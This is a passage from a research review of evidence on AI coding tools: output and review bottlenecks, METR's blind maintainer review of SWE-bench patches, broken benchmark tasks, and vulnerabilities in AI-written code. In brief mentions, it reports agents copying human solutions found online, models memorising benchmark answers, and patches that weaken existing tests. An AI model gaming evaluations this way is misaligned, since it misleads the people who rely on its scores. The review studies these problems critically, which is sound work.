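After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Resolved issues, which are tasks whose code has gone into production, did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. A real gain of 8%, for example, is still possible, but the results suggest that a good part of the extra code did not become finished work.

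Chen and Stratton also checked whether issues had become larger, which would hide a gain. They trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no change in the average predicted time. There is also no sign that firms used the gain to reduce their workforce, since the data rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%. The comparison still depends on the assumption that firms did not buy agents just when they expected to grow. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long legal approval, security checks and pilot projects took.

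The third study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

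That figure includes everything else that changed at the company. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, their preferred estimate was 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18% from adopting AI, neither significant at the 5% level, although these methods may understate an effect that grows with use.

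The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be chance. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers down in large, mature projects. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

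| Output compared with before | Demirer and colleagues (all tools) | Chen and Stratton (agents) | He and colleagues (raw change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 1.23 times | 2.1 times |
| Completed tasks | Not measured | At most 1.12 times | Not measured |
| Releases | 1.3 times | Not measured | Not measured |

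The figures in the top row differ so much partly because the studies define adoption differently. Demirer and colleagues measure individuals who took up the tools, often in their own public projects. Chen and Stratton count a whole firm as an adopter, including employees who never opened the tool. Comparing figures within each column is more informative. In the two studies that measure finished output, it rises less than pull requests do.

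### Review as the bottleneck

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per human reviewer. The company coped mainly by giving the work to automated reviewers, which went from covering about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

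The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that humans approved without comment stayed at roughly half. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, these figures imply that about nine times as many went without human review as before.

The changes that people did read took longer. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Overall delays had fallen by 2026 because the company sent fewer changes through human review, but the slowest tenth of changes with written human comments still took 73 hours or more, compared with about 63 before the surge.

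Chen and Stratton find the same bottleneck across the firms they studied. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers requested revisions to a larger share of changes. This could mean that more errors are also getting past reviewers, or that reviewers now catch a larger share of errors because they spend longer on each change. A count of revisions can't distinguish between the two.

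Reviews may be slow partly because nobody can explain the code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that a human author usually knows why they made a change the way they did, whereas tools tend to discard an agent's reasoning once the code is finished. The reviewer then has to work out the purpose of the change as well as check it. Osmani suggests attaching a record of the agent's decisions to each pull request.

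*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that open-source projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than those of human developers, although pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. Agents may have received narrower tasks that were easier to check, or projects may have merged their work without checking it. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. Time to merge is therefore a poor measure of review unless researchers also count the changes that nobody reviewed.

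Averages over pull requests can also give a few people too much weight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Pull requests with traces of AI use were less likely to receive a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines fell for pull requests with and without such traces. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but the ratio would also fall if they wrote the same number of comments on longer changes.

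### Whether a flat revert rate means unchanged quality

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier change broke something. At the company with the doubling target, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests between the start and end of the study. The share of pull requests that developers merged also fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is almost useless as a measure of quality here, because the company had loosened the review that decides what gets merged.

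Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge, but like the errors reviewers report, they include only faults that somebody notices. If the share of faulty changes doubled while the share of faults that developers notice and undo halved, the revert rate would stay the same. A flat rate shows unchanged quality only if developers still notice and undo the same share of faults.

The share of faults that developers handle by reverting a change may have fallen. When fewer people have read a change, fewer can trace a later fault back to it. Developers with an agent may also find it quicker to fix a fault than to undo the whole change. This fits the estimate by He and colleagues that AI use multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4, all pull requests by 1.8 and bug fixes by 2.6. Without the company's issue tracker, however, they can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired new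 AI-generated code or old faults that developers finally had time for. They also classified pull requests by title, and AI tools write titles that are easier to classify, which may have inflated the counts of reverts and bug fixes.

Growth in volume also lowers the measured revert rate, because this month's reverts mostly undo earlier changes but are divided by this month's larger total. If volume grows by 10% a month and a revert typically comes one month after the change, the measured rate is about 9% too low.

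He and colleagues tried a more direct test. In the week after merging an AI-labelled pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test covers only fixes by the same author within 14 days, so it would miss a fault that a colleague repaired or one that appeared a month later. It also doesn't show whether a fix touched the same files.

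The flat revert rate is therefore good evidence against a sudden rise in faults that visibly break the product, since users and colleagues would notice those even if nobody had reviewed the code. It is weak evidence about faults whose damage is hard to notice or appears late. He et al. acknowledge a similar limit, concluding that they found no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out some harm.

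Incident rates have similar problems. An incident is a failure in running software that a company records and responds to, so the count depends on how closely the company monitors its systems and how many people use them. The rate also depends on what the count is divided by. Releases rose 30% in the data of Demirer and colleagues. If incidents rose by the same percentage while pull requests grew to 2.5 times their earlier number, incidents per pull request would fall by almost half, even though users would experience 30% more failures.

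A fairer test would search equally hard for faults in changes merged before and after a company adopted AI. Researchers could draw random samples from both periods, hide the changes' dates and authors, and have the same people inspect them with the same effort. They could also follow every change for the same number of months and link each repair to the lines it corrected. That would show whether the share of faulty changes had risen, at least for faults that careful inspection can find.

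### A randomized trial of maintainability

Code can be free of faults and still be hard to change. If AI-assisted code is harder to understand, whoever extends it later will have more work, which counts of reverts or incidents don't measure. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, who worked on a small web application for finding recipes.

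In the first phase, developers wrote 76 valid solutions that added a feature to the application, 39 with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, Borg and colleagues randomly assigned new developers to extend one of these solutions without AI. Seventy-five of them finished, 40 on AI-assisted code and 35 on code written without AI. Since none of them used AI, any difference between the groups had to come from the code they received or from chance.

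| Outcome of the second phase | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Mean code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of lines that tests ran | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Mean self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. A separate Bayesian analysis suggests that code from habitual AI users led to slightly higher quality scores, by about 0.1 points. These results are the main controlled evidence against the claim that AI-assisted code is harder to maintain. The people who extended the code were experienced, with a median age in the forties.

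However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate slowdown. Borg and colleagues had calculated that the second phase needed 128 participants, and with 75 it had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The confidence interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on AI-assisted code. A 38-minute slowdown would be about 22% of the other group's median time.

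The times are also rough, because nearly half of the participants across both phases took breaks, and Borg and colleagues replaced many recorded times with the participants' own estimates. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. Many of the others may never have started, but if some gave up because the code was bad, the results leave out the people who found maintenance hardest.

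In the first phase, Borg and colleagues placed developers who liked working with AI in the AI group instead of assigning developers at random. That group had fewer experts in Java, the language of the application. The shortage probably worked against the AI-assisted code, which makes the lack of any visible harm somewhat more reassuring.

The quality score is harder to judge. It comes from CodeScene, which sells code analysis and employs the lead author, and it lowers a file's rating for patterns that tend to make code hard to follow. Averages of such scores can hide differences in both directions. Developers extending AI-assisted code more often added long compound conditions (18% against 3%), while the other group more often overused basic data types (26% against 8%).

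The score is also an average over the code base, so it does not reflect how much code there is to maintain. One participant in the first phase used AI to add 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500 lines and received the second-highest score of that phase. About 90% of the addition was comments, tests and a large library, but a later developer would still have to navigate it.

The tools date from late 2024, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and no participant handed the entire task to an autonomous agent. Each program was extended only once, and some participants found the extension trivial, so the trial could not measure difficulties that build up over hundreds of changes. Borg and colleagues cite an observational study of 806 GitHub projects in which adopting Cursor was followed by faster development, but also more complex code and more warnings from automated checks. Both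 results can be right if a single AI-assisted feature is as easy to extend as any other, but projects using AI accumulate code faster than their developers clean it up.

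## Judging code that passes its tests

Most published scores for AI coding ability come from tests alone, with no reviewer or later developer involved. A company announcing a new model usually reports the share of problems in a standard set, called a benchmark, that an automated grader marked as solved. SWE-bench Verified was among the most widely used of these benchmarks from 2024 until early 2026. Its grader accepts many patches that maintainers would refuse and rejects some that are correct.

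### How the grader scores a patch

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects and starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request that developers have since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to that code, and the grader runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen:

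- tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed
- regression tests, which passed before the human fix and should still pass, to catch damage to other features

A patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in both groups. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a later benchmark with longer tasks, has the same requirement.

Tests show only what the code does on the inputs the test writers chose. A patch that passes them can fix the example in the issue without solving the general problem, because the model misunderstood what the user wanted. It can also break a feature that the project doesn't test, or work correctly but be badly built.

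*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example of bad structure. The task was to write one function, LOG_WARNING, through which a C++ program would print all its warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the others straight to the error stream. The output is the same either way, so a test that compares the program's current output can't detect the problem. But if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go to the file.

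### METR's blind review by maintainers

METR's March 2026 study measured how often maintainers disagree with the grader. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from existing runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

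METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project in its historical state. The maintainers decided whether they would accept the patch or request changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to something they could merge. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their reviews highly.

METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers reviewed patches for the same issue in separate rounds and did not become noticeably stricter or more lenient when an issue returned.

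METR counted patches that failed the grader as refused, without review. To test this assumption, the maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and METR found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch.

### Correcting for noise in the reviewers' decisions

A maintainer's refusal doesn't prove that a patch is bad, since another maintainer might have accepted it. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had in fact merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR uses this figure as the highest score a patch's author could expect, and divides by it:

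corrected acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

So a model with a raw rate of 34% gets a corrected rate of 50%. The grader passes all the human patches, so its pass rate needs no correction. Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' raw acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. After correction, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

The two gaps together imply that the grader passed about 58% of the AI-generated patches and maintainers accepted about 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the patches that passed, or 58% after correction. If their judgement is the ground truth, the corrected figure means that about 42% of the passing patches were not good enough to merge. METR puts this share at roughly half.

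The correction is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so a raw 34% could become anything from 42% to 62% after correction. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. The calculation is the Rogan–Gladen estimator with the false-positive rate set to zero. If maintainers accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would mean that (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%, of the patches were good. METR's correction, which gives 50%, would then overstate the models' performance.

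Most refusals of human patches seem to have been over small details. The maintainers rated those patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting any patch rated more than 80% of the way there as successful. The models' scores were still roughly half of what the grader gave them, so strictness over small details doesn't explain the gap.

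### Faults of function and faults of style

Maintainers chose among three main reasons for refusing a patch: it didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, which covers wordy code and disregard for the project's conventions. The first two problems give users a program that doesn't work, while poor code quality mostly takes up later developers' time.

All of these faults occurred in patches that had passed every test, and the mix of faults varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more core functionality faults in 3.7 Sonnet's passing patches.

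With Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the grader rose from 51 to 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more than before. Patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models. A rising test score can therefore mean more mergeable patches or more patches that work but need rewriting.

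Because of this mixture, "would not be merged" is a broader category than "wrong". All the refusals matter when planning how many reviewers to hire, but only those for functional faults belong in an estimate of how many faulty programs reach users.

### How far METR's result reaches

Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The result applies to patches that someone would merge based on the tests alone.

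The review also differed from ordinary work. The maintainers had no continuous integration (the automatic builds, tests and style checks that a project runs on every proposed change). The issues were old, so a maintainer might have recognised a human patch that the project had already merged, which would make the human baseline too high. Nobody had told the agents to write tests, so METR asked reviewers to ignore missing ones, which favoured the models.

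Four maintainers is a small sample, however many patches they reviewed. The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between them may reflect how strict those two reviewers were. METR's confidence intervals account for chance variation among patches but not for the choice of maintainers.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Among models that were the best at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

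METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the grader's results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact ratio is unreliable because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length. But a forecast of when AI can do a day's work unaided will be too early if it is based on test results and the work has to pass a maintainer's review.

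### The earlier study of larger tasks

In August 2025, METR published a smaller study with a harsher result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average, drawn from two of the projects in METR's first developer trial. Its code passed the human author's tests on 38% of the tasks (±19 percentage points). METR inspected 15 of the pull requests, and none could be merged without changes.

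| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 from two projects | 95 from three projects |
| Average human change | Over 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
| Reviewers | METR, knowing that AI wrote the code | Maintainers, not told who wrote it |
| Missing tests counted as a fault | Yes | No |
| Passing patches fit to merge | 0 of 4 | About 39%, or 58% after correction |

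Only four of the inspected pull requests had passed the tests. None of the four was mergeable, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 53%. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, a fault that METR told maintainers to overlook in the later study. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the human author's tests missed. The results therefore don't show that models improved between the two studies or that larger tasks are harder to get merged, although both are likely.

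The more useful figure from 2025 is METR's estimate that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing pull request mergeable, about a third of the time the original task took. These were rough guesses by people who had not written the code, but they suggest that a passing patch can keep most of its value even if it is rejected.

METR had to discard several runs because the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. Since a copied solution works, no test of the finished code would have revealed the copying.

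### When the tests reject correct code

A grader can also be too strict. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to avoid this. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because its model o3 did not consistently solve them across 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

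The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a solution that gave the function any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description leaves out. One such task came from a human-written pull request that fixed three bugs, and its description covered only one of them, but its tests covered all three.

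The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it selected because a strong model kept failing them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362. Tasks that o3 always solved are unlikely to have tests that are impossible to pass, but they may have tests that are too easy.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. All the frontier models it examined could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the issue did not, along with the approximate software version that had introduced it. Memorised answers can partly offset the points a model loses to overly strict tests, without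 making its score any more accurate.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of all 731). A separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Any broken tasks that the filter missed would raise both percentages.

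If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 65.9%. At least 14 points of the best score, 80.3%, must then have come from tasks that the engineers considered broken. Some of those tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%. On other broken tasks, models may have guessed or remembered the unstated requirements.

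### Whether the two kinds of mistake cancel

Let g be the share of patches that pass the grader, x the share of passing patches that are not good enough, and y the share of failing patches that are. Then

true share of good patches = g·(1 − x) + (1 − g)·y

In METR's data, about 58% of patches pass the tests, and about 42% of those are unacceptable after correction. The tests wrongly rejected one patch among 27 issues, which suggests that about 4% of failing patches are acceptable. The true share of acceptable patches is then about 35%, and the wrongly rejected patches contribute less than 2 points of it. For the two kinds of mistake to cancel, about 57% of failing patches would have to be acceptable.

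OpenAI's 59.4% is close to that, but it is the share of faulty tasks, not the share of good patches that the grader rejects. The two differ because a task with an unfair test can still receive patches that deserve to fail. METR measured the share of good patches rejected directly, but on a small, non-random set of patches, mostly from models weaker than those of 2026. On hard tasks with stronger models, y could be much higher. But a model that passes 80% of its tasks fails only 20%, so unfair tests can hide at most 20 percentage points of good work, however high y is.

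### Newer models and FrontierCode

The newest model in METR's study dates from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the blind review with 2026 models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers from 36 open-source projects helped build its 150 tasks and specified what a patch must do for them to merge it.

Automated tests and an AI model apply the maintainers' criteria to the models' patches, which the maintainers don't read themselves. A patch scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion for faults that would stop a merge. Otherwise it receives a weighted share of the points, including points for lesser matters such as readability.

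Some of the checks go well beyond those in SWE-bench. One runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail, because a test that passes with the bug still present doesn't detect it. Another limits which files a patch may change. When a correct solution uses different names from the human one, an AI model adapts the tests to those names, which addresses the fault in the get_annotation task.

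Cognition's headline figure depends heavily on which tasks it covers. At the launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. Each set includes the smaller ones, so these scores imply about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50.

The 13.4% is an average score, not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch that clears every blocker but loses points for style might score 70%, so the share that clears every blocker is at least 13.4% and probably higher. The launch post does not report how human contributors would score, so FrontierCode has no counterpart to METR's 68%.

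Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, tests newer models on harder tasks. The human solutions change 67% more files than those in version 1.1, and each task has more blockers.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
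| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Scores are lower on version 2.0 because the benchmark is harder. It also separates models that looked similar before. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3 by 10 points on version 1.1 and by 28 on version 2.0. The gap may have widened partly because version 2.0 emphasizes requirements that a developer would infer without being told. For instance, if the same bug exists in two places and the issue mentions only one, the agent should fix both.

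In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition says its audits often found overlooked special cases in the merged code, and one audit found a security flaw. Human patches that have passed review are therefore an imperfect ground truth too.

Cognition has a commercial interest in this benchmark, since a low score for today's models supports its argument that coding agents still need the kind of work it sells. The benchmark's tasks are private, so outsiders can't check the criteria. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but in one place they describe this as fewer wrong solutions accepted, and in another as fewer errors of both kinds, which would include correct solutions rejected.

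According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, different models run in different agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so a score measures the model and the agent program together. Version 1.1 scores runs as zero if they looked up the solution online, a problem METR had to remove by hand in 2025.

### In what order to check a passing patch

The steps below begin with quick checks and functional faults, because comments on style are wasted if the patch solves the wrong problem. Security flaws need a separate search, since vulnerable code can pass all of these steps.

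1. Run the project's full set of tests, builds and style checks. A benchmark's tests may cover only part of the project, and machines do this work at almost no cost.
2. Read the issue before the patch, and write down what a fix must do, including anything a user would take for granted. A reviewer who reads the patch first can easily adopt the model's misunderstanding.
3. Run the patch's new tests on the old code. Any test meant to demonstrate the fix should fail there. Check too whether the patch has deleted or weakened an existing test.
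4. Try inputs that the tests leave out, and look for the same bug elsewhere in the code.
5. Find the other parts of the program that use the changed code, and question every changed file that the issue gives no reason to touch. This is where damage to other features is most likely to show.
6. Look last at structure, naming, documentation and the project's conventions. Faults here are often worth repairing instead of starting again, as METR's estimate of 26 minutes suggests, but that time belongs in any calculation of what the AI saved.

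## Counting security flaws in AI-written code

Code that passes its tests and satisfies a maintainer can still contain a vulnerability. Functional tests mostly use inputs that honest users would type, while attackers look for inputs nobody planned for. Researchers have counted vulnerabilities in AI-written code in four ways, and their results range from about 2% of code snippets to about 79% of working solutions. Most of these figures don't contradict each other, because the methods measure different things.

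| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Set tasks with a secure and an insecure solution | How often a model produces the insecure one | How often such tasks come up in real work |
| Scans of public repositories | How often code that people published matches known patterns of flaws | Flaws without a recognizable pattern, or AI use that nobody declared |
| User studies with and without AI | How AI changes the code that people hand in | Small effects, or effects that build up over years |
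| Published vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code | That confirmed flaws reached users | How common they are |

### SQL injection and the scanners that look for it

Many programs keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. To look up a user named Anna, a program might send this:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'Anna'`

A careless program builds the command by pasting whatever the visitor typed between the quotation marks. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the command becomes:

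`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every user. This is SQL injection, in which the database treats part of a visitor's text as a command. The fix is to send the command with a placeholder and send the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text only as data. Both versions of the program find Anna, so a test that looks up Anna won't reveal the flaw.

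A static scanner looks for such flaws by reading the code without running it. The simplest scanners search for suspicious text, such as a database command that the program assembles from pieces. More elaborate ones, such as GitHub's CodeQL, can follow a visitor's text through the program and warn if it reaches a database command without protection. Scanners usually label each finding with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of flaw types in which SQL injection is CWE-89.

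Scanners raise false alarms when harmless code resembles a flaw. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) describes a pattern meant to catch path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. An early version also matched ordinary lines that load a neighbouring file of the same program, which inflated the count for that flaw about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected the pattern.

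Static analysis tools also miss flaws. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, point out that CodeQL can't find logic errors or problems that appear only when the program runs. For example, if a web shop shows any customer's invoice to anyone who is logged in, the fault is a missing permission check, so no single line looks suspicious.

Checking scanner alarms by hand removes the false ones but takes a lot of work. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a study that ran several scanners on 2,315 C, C++ and C# files from DevGPT, a collection of code that developers obtained from AI models in their own work. The researchers confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, about 2% of the total, and the manual checking became the main bottleneck. Many files contained incomplete code, which made it hard to tell whether a flaw was real. AI models can't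 easily replace manual checking. When the researchers showed several models a file with a single line that wrote a message to an error log, the models reported several kinds of vulnerability where there were none.

Hand-checking only the flagged files can't show what the scanner missed. Also checking a random sample of the unflagged files provides the numbers needed to estimate the true rate with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

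### Veracode's 44%

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) is the source of the claim that AI introduces a vulnerability in about 44% of coding tasks. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, gave 11 new models 80 tasks that could each be completed securely or insecurely. GPT-5.5 did best, with secure code on 68% of the tasks, while six of the models scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode reports an average of 56%, which leaves 44% insecure.

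Results differ far more between types of flaw than between models. On average, models avoided weak encryption in 87% of the relevant tasks and SQL injection in 83%. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which a page runs a visitor's text as a program in other people's browsers, in only 15%. They avoided log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records, in only 12%. A test with equal numbers of encryption and SQL tasks would have produced an average of 85%, and one with equal numbers of the other two types would have produced about 14%. The 56% figure therefore depends on Veracode's choice of tasks at least as much as on the models.

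Veracode also says that security has hardly improved, because the average was 55% in its first report and is now 56%. That comparison is weak if the 56% covers more than 100 models tested over four years, as Veracode states on its summary page, because adding 11 new models would barely change such an average. For example, if 89 older models averaged 55% and 11 new ones averaged 64%, the overall average would still be 56%. The new models' scores are better evidence of slow progress, since more than half of them were 53% or lower.

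Veracode gives averages of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose models. No mixture of the two can average 56%, so the figures must cover different sets of models. Veracode also has a commercial interest in a high failure rate. Even an unbiased failure rate wouldn't show that AI does worse than people unless people had attempted the same tasks.

A small academic test found similar rates for newer models. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested four Claude models on 26 Python tasks designed around nine types of flaw and checked the results with the scanners CodeQL and Bandit. The scanners found no flaws in 54.4% of the first drafts from Claude Opus 4.8, 46.9% from Sonnet 4.6, 34.8% from Sonnet 5 and 30.6% from Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.6, so newer models do not necessarily write safer code.

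Surikov then had the models repair their code. When the models received the scanners' findings along with other advice, 65% to 75% of the repaired programs had no remaining findings. This probably overstates the improvement in security, because the same scanners produced the findings and checked the repairs. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs also introduced a type of finding new to the program. A repaired program therefore needs a complete new scan, not just a check that the old warning has disappeared.

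### Benchmarks that attack the finished program

Scanners can be wrong about whether a flaw is exploitable, so newer benchmarks run an actual attack. *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, or LSCBench, is the most recent, and Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, describe how they built it:

1. Take a software project with a known vulnerability and a known fix.
2. Remove the code around the vulnerability. Depending on the task, this may be a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project.
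3. Describe what the missing code must do, without mentioning security.
4. Have an AI agent write the missing code.
5. Run hidden tests of whether the code works, and then attack it to see whether the vulnerability is there.

Before using the tests, Wu and colleagues confirmed that the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and that the fixed code passed both. They had to rewrite many existing security tests. Some of these searched a program's text instead of attacking the program, so an agent could have passed them by adding the right comment.

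The six agents tested wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports archives uploaded by users. It wrote 33 checks, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the code read the uploaded files with a function that lets a file create arbitrary objects inside the program, so all four attacks succeeded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same function and passed all the functional and security tests.

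Earlier benchmarks that required code to be both correct and secure gave similarly low scores. In early 2025, *BaxBench* tested 11 models on 392 tasks that involved writing the server side of a web application, and even the best models rarely met both requirements. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) covers memory errors in C and C++, and *DualGauge* (2025) has models write programs from a description alone. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features of Python projects. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an agent and accepting its code with little or no inspection.

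| Benchmark | Tasks | Models tested | Best share both working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureVibeBench* | 105 in C and C++ | Five, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.8% |
| *DualGauge* | Programs in several languages | 42 model configurations and three agents | Under 15% in every language |
| SusVibes | 186 in Python | Four, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro | 12.9% |
| LSCBench | 450 in seven languages | Six, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.1% |

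The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend. In SusVibes, the agent that most often wrote working code used Claude 4 Sonnet. Its solutions worked for 57% of the tasks but were both working and secure for only 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

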